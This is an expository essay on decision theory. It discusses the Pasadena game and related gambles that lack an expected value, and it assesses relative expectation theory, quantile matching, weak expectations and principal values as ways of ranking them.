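# "Making Ado Without Expectations": Choosing Among Gambles That Have No Expected Value

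## How a gamble can lack an expected value

Decision theory studies how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of the option's possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Some gambles have no expected value, even though their rules specify every payoff and probability, so the standard rule cannot rank them. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about how to choose among such gambles. In *Making Ado Without Expectations*, Mark Colyvan and Alan Hájek (2016) assess two of the proposals. Their paper is hard to follow without knowing the games that started the dispute.

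### From a coin bet to the St Petersburg game

Suppose a bet on one toss of a fair coin gives a utility of 10 for heads and −4 for tails. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the chooser. It need not match amounts of money, since a tenth million may improve a life less than the first one did. The bet's expected value is 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × (−4) = 3, so it ranks above a sure 2 and below a sure 4. Each way the chance process can turn out is a state, and this bet has two, heads and tails.

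A gamble can also have infinitely many states. The most famous example is the St Petersburg game, which goes back to a letter that Nicolas Bernoulli wrote in 1713. A player tosses a fair coin until the first heads, and if that is toss n, the payoff is 2^n. The probability of a first heads on toss n is 1/2^n, so every state adds exactly 1 to the expected value:

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...

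This sum passes every finite number, so the expected value is infinite. The game therefore ranks above any sure payoff, even though three plays in four pay 4 or less. Sprenger and Heesen remark in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations* that few people would pay much to play it. If the payoffs were dollars, one could make the sum finite by supposing that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. That reply fails when the payoffs are in utility to begin with, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) points out. Although the ranking is strange, the game's expected value still determines how it compares with any sure payoff.

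### The Pasadena game

In *Vexing expectations*, Nover and Hájek (2004) altered the payoffs so that the game has no expected value, not even an infinite one. In their Pasadena game, the player again tosses a fair coin until the first heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. The table gives the first five states. It also includes Petrograd and Altadena, which add one unit to every payoff in St Petersburg and Pasadena, respectively.

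| First heads on toss | Probability | St Petersburg | Petrograd | Pasadena | Altadena | Pasadena payoff × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 5 | −2 | −1 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 9 | 8/3 | 11/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 17 | −4 | −3 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32 | 33 | 32/5 | 37/5 | 1/5 |

The last column, added in the order of the tosses, is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 and so on. The running total (1, 0.5, 0.83, 0.58, 0.78 and so on) rises and falls by smaller and smaller amounts and approaches the natural logarithm of 2 (ln 2, about 0.69). A player might conclude that the game is worth 0.69.

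But suppose the player adds the same numbers by taking two gains for each loss:

(1 + 1/3 − 1/2) + (1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4) + (1/9 + 1/11 − 1/6) + ...

Every gain and every loss still appears exactly once, and yet the total is now 1.5 ln 2, or about 1.04, as Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, point out. A little algebra shows where the extra comes from. Write out the toss-order series, and under it write half of the same series, spaced so that its terms fall beneath the even-numbered ones:

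1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + 1/7 − 1/8 + ... = ln 2

0 + 1/2 + 0 − 1/4 + 0 + 1/6 + 0 − 1/8 + ... = 0.5 ln 2

Adding the two lines column by column gives 1 + 0 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 0 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …. This is the two-gains-per-loss series with zeros inserted, so that series must total 1.5 ln 2. Taking one gain for every two losses instead gives half of ln 2, about 0.35.

The series is conditionally convergent, which means that it has a total in one order but a different total, or none, in another. Riemann proved that the terms of such a series can be reordered to give any total. One can reach 100, for example, by adding gains until the running total passes 100, then losses until it drops below 100, and repeating. There are always enough gains left to do this, because 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + ... grows without limit, and the same is true of the losses. The overshoots shrink towards zero because the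 terms do. Raising the target without limit along the way makes the total infinite.

Vallentyne and Lauwers also state when this trouble arises. A gamble has no expected value if its probability-weighted gains and its probability-weighted losses both have infinite sums. If at least one of the sums is finite, the expected value exists, though it may be infinite, and the order of adding makes no difference. A gamble with weighted gains of 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, which sum to 4/3, and weighted losses of 1/2, 1/8, 1/32 and so on, which sum to 2/3, is worth 2/3 in any order. The St Petersburg game has no losses, so its expected value is infinite. In the Pasadena game, the gains (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + ...) and the losses (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + ...) both grow without limit. Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, represents each weighted gain as a box above a line and each weighted loss as a box below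 it, so that the expected value is the area above minus the area below. For the Pasadena game, that means subtracting one infinite area from another.

Nover and Hájek argue that the sum need not follow the order of the tosses. They imagine someone who writes the payoff for each outcome on its own card, drops the stack, and picks the cards up in a different order. The game hasn't changed, since each card still pairs the same result with the same payoff, and nothing in the rules makes one order of the cards the right one. It also helps their case that the player receives a single payoff, for whichever outcome occurs, and collects nothing while the coin keeps landing tails. A wheel with sectors covering a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of its rim could offer the same payoffs at the same probabilities in one spin, with no sequence of tosses for the sum to follow.

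Alan Baker disagrees in *Putting Expectations in Order*, arguing that standard decision theory is sensitive to order and should be. Baker thinks the problem with the Pasadena game is that the theory gives too many conflicting verdicts, while Nover and Hájek think it gives none. On either view, a player deciding whether to pay 0.9 for a turn still needs a reason to choose between the toss order, which counts against paying, and the two-gains-per-loss order, which counts in favour.

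### Why the gap matters for choice

Pasadena's lack of an expected value is harder to dismiss when there are two games to choose between. Altadena pays one unit more than Pasadena whichever toss brings the first heads, so a player is certain to do better in Altadena than they would have done in Pasadena with the same tosses. Yet Altadena's gains and losses also both sum to infinity, so it has no expected value either. Since neither game has a higher expected value than the other, the standard rule permits either choice.

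The standard rule also fails to rank Petrograd above St Petersburg, even though both games have expected values. Petrograd, which Colyvan introduced in 2008, pays one unit more than St Petersburg in every state, but infinity plus one is still infinity, so the rule treats the two games as a tie. In this pair, as in Pasadena and Altadena, the better game dominates the worse one, meaning that it pays at least as much in every state and more in some. Few principles of choice are less controversial than preferring the dominant option, yet the standard rule does not recommend it in either case. Wilkinson's *Flummoxing expectations* (2024) still opens with Pasadena and Altadena as a case where the right ranking seems obvious and expected value does not supply it.

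Nobody has ever offered anyone the Pasadena game, but it still poses a practical problem because even a small chance of playing it leaves an ordinary option without an expected value. Suppose any ordinary option brings some small probability q of ending up in the Pasadena game. The option's gains then include q × (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + ...), which is infinite however small q is, and its losses include q × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + ...), which is infinite too. By the test above, the option has no expected value, even if q is one in a billion billion.

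Even a tiny credence in the Pasadena game can stop expected value from settling an ordinary choice. Hájek and Michael Smithson illustrated this in 2012 with a choice of dinner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. Pizza may come burnt or perfect, Chinese food may come over-spiced or just right, and the diner weighs these possibilities in the usual way. If the diner also gives the tiniest credence to either dinner leading to the Pasadena game, expected value can no longer settle what to eat. Dominance cannot settle it either, because Hájek and Smithson stipulate that neither dinner is better in every state. The St Petersburg game causes a similar problem, except that any option with some chance of leading to it, and no infinite losses, becomes infinitely good, so all such options tie.

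The only complete protection within the standard rule is to assign the Pasadena game a probability of exactly zero. That is a strong claim about a game that can be described in two sentences, though someone who doubts that utility can grow without limit may accept it.

### The dispute from 2004 to 2016

Nover and Hájek presented this as a paradox for decision theory, in some respects worse than the St Petersburg game. Besides the appeal to a privileged order, they considered and rejected two ways of excluding the problem by stipulation, which were to restrict the theory to finitely many states or to utilities with an upper and a lower limit.

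The first reply in *Mind* was Colyvan's *No Expectations* (2006), which argued that the Pasadena game exposes a limitation of the standard theory that dominance reasoning can largely overcome. Colyvan called the question of whether to play the game ill-posed, and recommended a pluralism that uses both dominance and expected value as rules of choice. Dominance immediately ranks Altadena above Pasadena, but it cannot rank Pasadena against a sure 1 or against not playing, because Pasadena pays more than either in some states and less in others. Even the comparison with Altadena is fragile. If Altadena paid a unit less than Pasadena only in the state where the first heads comes on toss 100, neither game would dominate the other, yet a player would have almost as much reason to prefer Altadena as before, because that state is so improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects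 that if any chance of playing Pasadena leaves a gamble with no expected value, as in the dinner example, the expected value rule could be inapplicable to nearly every decision.

Hájek and Nover replied in *Perplexing Expectations* (2006) that whether to play is a well-posed question. They granted that the axioms behind current decision theory leave the game's value indeterminate, but suggested that further axioms might determine it. The axioms of decision theory are conditions on preference. Transitivity, for example, requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of the two is preferred. For ordinary gambles, conditions like these are enough to prove that anyone who meets them ranks options by expected value.

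In 2008 Terrence Fine proved that the standard axioms are consistent with any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games. Breaking the Pasadena game into parts helps show why. It is a half chance of 2 units, if the first toss is heads, and a half chance of a second game, which covers everything that can happen after a first tails. Someone who values Pasadena at 100 must then value the second game at 198, since 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 198 = 100. The second game splits in the same way into a half chance of losing 2 and a half chance of a third game, which must be worth 398. After any finite number of these steps, a game with infinitely many states is left over, and its value can be whatever makes the total come to 100, so the payoffs already split off never determine the value of the whole game.

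So a chooser can obey all those axioms and still rank Pasadena above Altadena, which violates dominance, and above St Petersburg. Hájek and Nover, in *Complex Expectations*, treated the theorem as a reductio of the standard theory and renewed their call for new axioms. Their reading seems better than treating the theorem as good news because it shows that the standard theory can accommodate these games without contradiction. Even if it is consistent, a theory that allows a preference for a game that is certain to pay a unit less is missing a constraint. Kenny Easwaran, in *Strong and weak expectations* (2008), looked for that constraint in the average payoff over many repeated plays of a game.

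In *Making Do Without Expectations*, published in *Mind* in July 2016, Paul Bartha made a further proposal for evaluating a game with no expectation. Bartha's approach, relative utility theory, measures one gamble against a second, using a third, worse gamble as the base point. In a response in the same issue, Colyvan and Hájek consider this theory alongside Colyvan's relative expectation theory, which ranks two gambles by the expected value of the difference between their payoffs. They ask how well each theory gives the intuitive answers where expected values are unavailable, and conclude that both make some progress on the problems but neither solves all of them.

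## Comparing two gambles by their differences

Colyvan proposed relative expectation theory in 2008. A chooser subtracts one gamble's payoffs from the other's, then takes the expected value of the differences. The standard method does these two steps in the opposite order.

### How the rule works

To compare gamble X with gamble Y, a chooser takes four steps:

1. List the states that the two gambles share, with the probability of each.
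2. In each state, subtract Y's payoff from X's.
3. Multiply each difference by the probability of its state.
4. Add the results. Prefer X if the total is positive and Y if it is negative.

If state i has probability pᵢ and the gambles pay xᵢ and yᵢ in it, their total weighted difference is p₁(x₁ − y₁) + p₂(x₂ − y₂) + … . This sum must be the same whatever order the terms are added in, so the positive terms and the negative terms cannot both add up to infinity.

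For everyday gambles, the rule agrees with expected value. The coin bet that pays 10 on heads and −4 on tails differs from a sure 2 by 8 on heads and −6 on tails. Weighting each difference by its probability of 1/2 gives 4 − 3 = 1, which equals the bet's expected value, 3, minus the sure 2. Altadena pays 1 more than Pasadena in every state, so the weighted sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. The huge gains and losses that leave each game without an expected value cancel within each state, so they never enter the sum.

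Dominance already ranks those two games, so the rule proves more useful where neither game dominates. Vallentyne and Lauwers compare St Petersburg with a version that pays 0.2 less if the first toss is heads and 1 more in every other state:

| First heads on toss | Probability | St Petersburg | Altered game | Difference | Difference × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
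| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 17 | 1 | 1/16 |

The gains sum to 0.5 and the only loss is 0.1, so the altered game is better by 0.4. The rule also handles the version of Altadena that pays one unit less than Pasadena if the first heads comes on toss 100. That version is better than Pasadena by 1 − 1/2^99, which is almost exactly 1.

Vallentyne and Lauwers explain that calling the altered game 0.4 units better than St Petersburg means it is exactly as good as St Petersburg with 0.4 added to every payoff. A player holding a ticket for St Petersburg should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.4 to swap. The claim involves no arithmetic with infinity, even though both games are infinitely valuable.

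### Pairs that the rule cannot rank

The difference between two gambles may lack an expected value. Pasadena minus a sure 0 is Pasadena, so the rule cannot determine whether to play Pasadena or decline. It ranks Altadena above Pasadena without determining whether either is worth playing. The rule also cannot rank some games that both have infinite expected values. Vallentyne and Lauwers describe a game that pays, in each state, the St Petersburg payoff plus the Pasadena payoff. The difference between this game and St Petersburg is Pasadena, which has no expected value. Meacham considers this the least serious of the rule's problems, since it isn't obvious what the right answer would be.

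For some pairs, the answer does seem obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Martin Peterson's example of two games, Leningrad and Leningradskij. Both pay 2^n when the first heads comes on toss n. Leningradskij adds a free play of St Petersburg if the first heads comes on toss 2, which has probability 1/4, and Leningrad adds one if it comes on toss 3, which has probability 1/8. Leningradskij looks better because its bonus is twice as likely. But the difference between the games is infinitely good if the first heads comes on one of those tosses and infinitely bad if it comes on the other, so its expected value doesn't exist. Vallentyne and Lauwers accept the consequence and hold that neither game is better and that they are not equally good.

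Colyvan's rule also runs into trouble when the choice affects the probabilities. Suppose, in an example of Meacham's, that someone can make a big or a small bet on how Smith's coin will land. The big bet wins 2 on tails and loses 2 on heads, while the small bet wins or loses 1. Smith is a friend, and on hearing of a big bet will toss a coin that lands tails two times in three. If the bet is small, Smith won't hear of it and will toss a fair coin. The big bet has an expected value of 2/3 and the small bet has an expected value of 0, so standard theory recommends the big bet. Colyvan's rule can't compare the two bets, because it needs a single probability for tails, and that probability is 2/3 on one option and 1/2 on the other. Colyvan and Hájek also discuss this limitation. It is awkward for a theory meant to extend expected value, since expected value handles such cases easily.

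Meacham notes that the difficulty doesn't arise in causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about. A causal theorist can use states such as "the coin would land tails after a big bet and heads after a small one", whose probabilities the bettor cannot affect. But the two bets then depend on different facts about the world, which causes another problem when the payoffs are unbounded.

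### Games on different devices

Colyvan and Hájek raise the problem with two bets. One pays $5 if a coin lands heads, and the other pays $6 if a die lands on an even number. Both pay nothing otherwise. The coin bet's states are heads and tails, while the die bet's are even and odd, so we cannot subtract the payoffs state by state. They propose treating equally probable states as if they were the same state. If we pair heads with even and tails with odd, the die bet pays $1 more with probability one half, so it is better by 50 cents.

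Meacham has two objections. The first is that a chooser need not describe the bets this way. The coin and the die will both land somehow, so the chooser could equally well list four joint states: heads and even, heads and odd, tails and even, and tails and odd. The die bet's advantages in these states are $1, −$5, $6 and $0, which again average 50 cents. The choice of list makes no difference to the average for bets like these, but it determines whether the rule gives any answer for Altadena and Pasadena played with separate coins.

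Pairing equally probable outcomes of the two coins makes Altadena better by 1, as before. But if we compare the games across all joint states of the two coins, the total difference doesn't exist. The states where the Pasadena coin lands heads on the first toss are enough to show this. Pasadena pays 2 in all of them, so the difference is Altadena's payoff minus 2. Altadena's probability-weighted gains and losses each add up to infinity, and subtracting 2 from every payoff makes neither sum finite. Yet the player will play only one of the games, and it is hard to see why it should matter whether the other game uses the same coin.

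The other objection is that requiring equal probabilities is too demanding. Suppose each game runs on a wheel, and the Altadena wheel's first two sectors have probabilities 0.51 and 0.24 instead of 1/2 and 1/4. The change is small and improves the Altadena game, but the remedy fails because those sectors have no partners on the Pasadena wheel. Meacham makes the point with two slightly different coins, which is less convincing. If a coin lands tails with probability 0.4999, the weighted payoffs shrink fast enough for Altadena to have an ordinary expected value. With the altered wheel, Altadena still has none.

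### Matching outcomes by rank

Meacham's alternative, the core of what Meacham calls Difference Minimizing Theory, ignores states when it pairs payoffs. Arrange each gamble's outcomes from worst to best along a line of length 1, giving each outcome a stretch as long as its probability. Then subtract one gamble's payoff from the other's at every point on the line and add up the area between them. If X(p) is the payoff of X at point p, and Y(p) is the payoff of Y there, the amount by which X is better is

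∫₀¹ [X(p) − Y(p)] dp.

Statisticians call X(p) a quantile, so this is quantile matching. For the coin and the die, both bets pay nothing on the first half of the line, and on the second half they pay $5 and $6. The die bet is again better by 50 cents. The middle of the line for Pasadena and Altadena looks like this:

| Part of the line | Length | Pasadena | Altadena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/48 to 1/12 | 1/16 | −4 | −3 |
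| 1/12 to 1/3 | 1/4 | −2 | −1 |
| 1/3 to 5/6 | 1/2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5/6 to 23/24 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 11/3 |

Larger and larger losses fill shorter and shorter stretches toward the left end of the line, and larger and larger gains do the same toward the right. Neither game has a worst or a best outcome, but every point inside the line has a definite payoff. Altadena pays one unit more at each of them, so it is better by 1, whether the games use the same coin or separate ones. The comparison also works for the altered wheel. On a stretch of length 0.01, Altadena now pays 3 where Pasadena pays −2, and on the rest of the line it still pays 1 more, so Altadena is better by 0.99 + 0.05 = 1.04. For Smith's bets, the big bet is better by 2/3, which matches the difference in expected value.

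Quantile matching is easy to confuse with pairing equally probable states. Wilkinson credits Colyvan and Hájek with a version of quantile matching, but the remedy Meacham attributes to them requires equal probabilities and does not use rank.

Pairing by rank keeps the area between two gambles as small as possible, which is why it gives answers more often than Colyvan's rule. It also never contradicts that rule. Suppose Colyvan's rule gives a finite total for X against Y, and we cap both gambles so that gains above 1,000 count as 1,000 and losses beyond 1,000 count as losses of 1,000. The capped gambles have ordinary expected values, so the difference between those values is the same however we pair the outcomes. As the cap rises without limit, this difference approaches both Colyvan's total and the quantile total, so the two totals are equal. Anyone who accepts Colyvan's rule can therefore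 object to quantile matching only over the pairs of gambles that Colyvan's rule leaves unranked.

Two principles follow from quantile matching. The first, stochastic equivalence, requires that two gambles with the same probabilities of the same payoffs be equally good or, in Meacham's wording, that both be permissible or neither. Such gambles are identical once their outcomes are in order, so the area between them is zero. The second, stochastic dominance, forbids choosing a dominated gamble. One gamble stochastically dominates another if its chance of paying at least x is at least as high for every x and higher for some x.

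The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates stochastic dominance with the Moscow game, which has the same payoffs as St Petersburg but uses a coin that lands heads only 40% of the time. Longer runs of tails are more likely, so every large payoff is too. Stochastic dominance no longer applies, the encyclopedia notes, once the better game carries a small risk of a slightly lower prize, which raises the question of how to rank such games without being arbitrary. If Moscow paid 1 instead of 2 for heads on the first toss, neither game would stochastically dominate the other, because only St Petersburg would be certain to pay at least 2. Quantile matching still ranks Moscow higher, since it trails by a finite area and leads by an infinite one. The same reasoning puts Leningradskij above Leningrad. Leningrad has the better chance of paying at least 9 (1/4 against 3/16), so Leningradskij does not stochastically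 dominate it, but Leningrad's total lead is finite and Leningradskij's is infinite.

### Double or nothing

So far, quantile matching has filled the gaps with answers that most people would welcome. It gives a less welcome answer in a case that Meacham adapts from Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane. Colyvan and Hájek discuss a similar case, which they credit to the philosopher James Joyce.

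The case is simpler if St Petersburg pays half its usual amounts: 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A player can choose this game, or the same game followed by a second coin toss that doubles the winnings on heads and reduces them to nothing on tails. Someone who has won 8 and cares only about expected value would be indifferent to the second toss, since an even chance of 16 or nothing also has an expected value of 8. The same holds for any other amount, so it seems that agreeing to the second toss in advance should make no difference.

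Subtracting state by state doesn't confirm this. If the first heads comes on toss n, the plain game pays 2^(n−1). The second coin then either doubles that amount or removes it, and each of these joint states has probability 1/2^(n+1). The plain game is behind by 2^(n−1) in the first state and ahead by the same amount in the second, so the weighted differences are −1/4 and +1/4. Because this holds for every n, the sum has infinitely many terms of each kind and doesn't converge, so Colyvan's rule gives no ranking.

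Quantile matching uses only the chances of each payoff:

| Payoff | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain game | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Double or nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

Both games give the same chance of each prize of 2 or more. They differ only in that the plain game gives a 1/2 chance of winning 1, while the other gives a 1/2 chance of winning nothing, so the plain game is better by 1/2. The plain game also stochastically dominates the other, so anyone who accepts stochastic dominance as a principle of choice must refuse the second toss in advance, even though the toss would be fair after every possible win.

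A third option, "nothing or double", reverses the second coin, so that tails doubles the winnings and heads removes them. In every state, the plain game's payoff is the average of the other two games' payoffs, yet the plain game is better than each of them by 1/2.

Meacham accepts these results and argues that the intuitions against them come from finite cases. Replacing one outcome with an even chance of double or nothing leaves a gamble's value unchanged, and so does any finite number of such replacements, but infinitely many can change it. For example, a sure 1 can be replaced with an even chance of 2 or 0, then the 2 with an even chance of 4 or 0, and so on. Every step is fair, but the chance of ending with anything halves each time, and in the limit the sure 1 becomes a sure 0. This is a good reason to distrust endless sequences of fair swaps, but it doesn't quite settle the case at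 hand. The double-or-nothing game replaces each original outcome only once, while the sure 1 vanishes through repeated doubling of the same prize. A defender of the second toss could therefore allow only one replacement per outcome.

### Must equal chances mean equal value?

In *Preference for equivalent random variables* (2009), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane prove that stochastic equivalence contradicts some plausible assumptions about preference. Meacham's simplified version of the proof adds two games to the plain one. "Double or one" doubles the winnings if the second coin lands heads and pays 1 if it lands tails. "One or double" pays 1 on heads and doubles the winnings on tails.

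| First heads on toss | Second coin | Plain game | Double or one | One or double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | Tails | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Heads | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | Tails | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Heads | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | Tails | 4 | 1 | 8 |

All three games offer a half chance of 1, a quarter chance of 2, an eighth chance of 4 and so on, so stochastic equivalence makes a chooser indifferent among them. But in every row, the last two payoffs add up to one more than twice the plain payoff. The argument turns that extra unit into a contradiction:

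1. If a chooser is indifferent between two games, then the difference between them, taken as a gamble in its own right, should be no better or worse than nothing. So "double or one minus plain" is on a level with 0, and so is "plain minus one or double".
2. Two gambles that are each on a level with 0 should be on a level with each other.
3. By the reasoning of step 1, the difference between those two gambles should also be on a level with 0.
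4. But that difference is "double or one" plus "one or double" minus twice the plain game, which pays 1 in every state. A sure 1 is better than 0.

Vallentyne and Lauwers agree with Seidenfeld and colleagues that two gambles can offer the same chances of the same payoffs without being equally good. Their example is a pair of St Petersburg games that pay out in alternate states, where the states have probabilities 1/4, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 and so on. One game pays 4, 0, 8, 0, ... and the other pays 0, 4, 0, 8, .... The state-by-state differences are 4, −4, 8, −8 and so on. Multiplied by the probabilities, they become 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, which has no sum, and Vallentyne and Lauwers conclude that the games are incomparable. The two-coin Altadena case shows a problem with this position. If we add a unit to every payoff of the first game, the weighted differences still have no sum. A player would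 then have no reason to prefer the first game, even though it offers the same chances as the second with an extra unit on every prize.

According to Meacham, Colyvan and Hájek take results like these as grounds for caution about stochastic equivalence and stochastic dominance but don't commit themselves either way. That caution is hard to reconcile with pairing equally probable states, which makes the alternating games equal once each prize is matched with an equal prize.

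Meacham keeps stochastic equivalence and rejects step 2. Being "on a level" can mean that two gambles have the same value, or merely that neither is better. "Double or one minus plain" combines infinite weighted gains with infinite weighted losses, and nobody has shown that it is worth exactly 0. We can say only that it is neither better nor worse than 0, and this weaker relation isn't transitive. For example, "double or nothing minus plain" is also neither better nor worse than 0, yet "double or one minus plain" is better than it, since it pays one unit more whenever the second coin lands tails and the same otherwise.

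That reply works, but only for someone willing to leave some gambles unranked. It also affects step 1, though Meacham doesn't dwell on this. Quantile matching gives the plain game and "double or one" the same value, but the difference between them has no settled value. So two games can be equally good even though a gamble that pays the difference between them is not equal in value to getting nothing. Colyvan's rule can never give that result, because it ranks two games by the value of that gamble.

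Meacham's main argument for accepting this drawback is that only chances and payoffs seem relevant to the choice. Someone who cares only about money wants to know how much each option might pay and how likely each amount is. The player is no richer for winning an amount on one coin rather than another, or for what the rejected game would have paid on the same tosses. This argument seems right when the player is choosing one game from two, and it favours quantile matching over state-by-state subtraction. Neither method alone can rank Pasadena against a sure 0, because putting Pasadena's payoffs in order leaves an infinite area on both sides of zero.

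## Valuing one gamble by repeated play or against a third

To decide whether to play the Pasadena game, a player needs a way to value it on its own. In *Strong and weak expectations*, Easwaran looks for that value in repeated plays. Bartha starts instead from the chooser's preferences among gambles.

### The average over many plays

Suppose someone plays a gamble n times independently and averages the payoffs. If the gamble has an expected value, then by the weak law of large numbers, the probability that the average lies within any chosen margin of that value approaches 1 as n grows. By the strong law, if the plays went on forever, the running average would converge to the expected value with probability 1.

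Pasadena shows how the laws differ. The average over n Pasadena plays is near ln 2 with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. In an endless run, though, the running average never settles there, because rare, enormous payoffs keep moving it away. A payoff on play k moves the average by about 1 or more if it is larger than k in size. Between play 2^m and play 2^(m+1), the expected number of such payoffs is roughly proportional to 1/m. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, a player who never stopped would almost surely get infinitely many of them.

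Easwaran calls the number in the weak-law condition a gamble's weak expectation and the number in the strong-law condition its strong expectation. A finite strong expectation is just an ordinary expected value, so Pasadena has none. Vallentyne and Lauwers give a two-step test, taken from probability textbooks, for a finite weak expectation:

1. Multiply a number x by the probability of a payoff, gain or loss, that is larger than x in size. The product must shrink to zero as x grows.
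2. Replace every payoff larger than x in size with zero, and take the expected value of the resulting gamble. This cut-off expectation must approach a finite number as x grows, and that number is the weak expectation.

In Pasadena, a first heads on toss n brings a payoff of size 2^n/n. From the second toss on, a payoff larger in size requires n tails in a row, which has probability 1/2^n. Multiplying 2^n/n by this probability gives 1/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Dropping all payoffs larger in size than 2^n/n leaves the first n terms of the toss-order series. That series converges to ln 2, so Pasadena's weak expectation is ln 2, or about 0.69.

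This gives a reply to Nover and Hájek's shuffled cards. As x grows, the payoffs enter the sum from smallest to largest, and shuffling the cards doesn't change that order. In Pasadena it happens to match the order of the tosses. Altadena's average is always one unit higher, so its weak expectation is about 1.69. The diner who gives a tiny probability q to ending up in the Pasadena game can add q × ln 2 to the value of the meal.

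Some gambles fail the test. Vallentyne and Lauwers describe a symmetric St Petersburg game that pays 4 or −4 with probability 1/4 each, 8 or −8 with probability 1/8 each, 16 or −16 with probability 1/16 each, and so on. Its cut-off expectation is always 0, because each gain cancels an equally likely loss. But a payoff larger than 4 in size has probability 1/2, one larger than 8 has probability 1/4, and so on, so the product of the size and the probability of exceeding it is 2 every time. Over 1,024 plays, there is an 86% chance that at least one payoff exceeds 1,024 in size and so contributes more than 1 to the average by itself. Over about a million plays, the chance that a payoff's size exceeds the number of plays is still 86%. In the Pasadena game, that chance is 12% for 1,024 plays and 6% for about a million.

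### From the long run to a single play

The argument for using weak expectations as prices is that anyone who pays more will regret it in the long run. A player who pays 0.8 for every turn at Pasadena will almost surely be behind after enough turns, and one who pays 0.6 will almost surely be ahead. But this can take a very large number of turns. The chance that a single payoff shifts the average payoff by more than 1 stays above 1% until the player has had more than 10^28 turns.

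J. McKenzie Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what one play is worth. Alexander concludes that players shouldn't value single plays this way without further information. An ordinary expected value can also differ greatly from what a single play is likely to pay. A one-in-a-million chance of 10 million has an expected value of 10, though a single play almost always pays nothing. But the case for expected value doesn't depend on repetition, since the axioms of preference already support it for a single ordinary gamble. Fine's theorem shows that those axioms leave Pasadena's value open, so the argument for ln 2 depends entirely on the long run.

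Small changes to Pasadena show how much weight weak expectations give to remote possibilities. Vallentyne and Lauwers consider a version that raises every gain by 1%. This adds 0.01 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + ...) to the cut-off expectation, which then grows without limit, so the weak expectation is infinite. By the same reasoning, lowering every gain by 1% makes the weak expectation minus infinity, and a player should accept any sure loss, however large, to avoid a single turn. Yet the cut-off expectation of this worse game stays positive until it includes cases where the first heads comes after toss 10^59. It is hard to believe that the value of one turn should depend on such remote possibilities, although anyone who accepts an infinite value for St Petersburg already gives remote possibilities a good deal of weight.

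Supporters of weak expectations differ in their confidence in the rule. Vallentyne finds it compelling for finite values. Lauwers accepts it for one-stage gambles but not for compound ones, where the prize may be another gamble. Sprenger and Heesen deny that weak expectations have the normative force Easwaran gives them and favour bounded utilities.

### Cutting off the largest payoffs

Bartha proved in 2016 that some gambles resembling Pasadena lack even a weak expectation. Bartha's example is the Arroyo game. One can also make a gamble without a weak expectation by keeping Pasadena's weighted payoffs and changing the probabilities, so that outcome n has probability 1/(n(n + 1)):

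| Outcome | Probability | Payoff | Payoff × probability | Size of payoff × chance of a larger one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 |
| 2 | 1/6 | −3 | −1/2 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 4 | 1/3 | 4 × 1/4 = 1 |
| 4 | 1/20 | −5 | −1/4 | 5 × 1/5 = 1 |

The last column never shrinks, so the average over many plays doesn't converge. The cut-off expectation still approaches ln 2, as it does for the Pasadena game.

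Easwaran's later proposal, in *Principal Values and Weak Expectations* (2014), uses the cut-off expectation without requiring the average to settle. The number the cut-off expectation approaches is the gamble's principal value. The gamble in the table has a principal value of ln 2, and Meacham notes that the proposal also handles the Arroyo game.

Without some restriction, the proposal would value the symmetric St Petersburg game at 0. Adding one unit to every payoff should then give a game worth 1. Instead, the cut-off expectation swings back and forth as larger payoffs come in:

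| Cut-off | Payoff that enters | Probability | Cut-off expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | 1/4 | −0.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 7 | −7 | 1/8 | −0.375 |
| 9 | 9 | 1/8 | 0.75 |
| 15 | −15 | 1/16 | −0.1875 |
| 17 | 17 | 1/16 | 0.875 |
| 31 | −31 | 1/32 | −0.09375 |
| 33 | 33 | 1/32 | 0.9375 |

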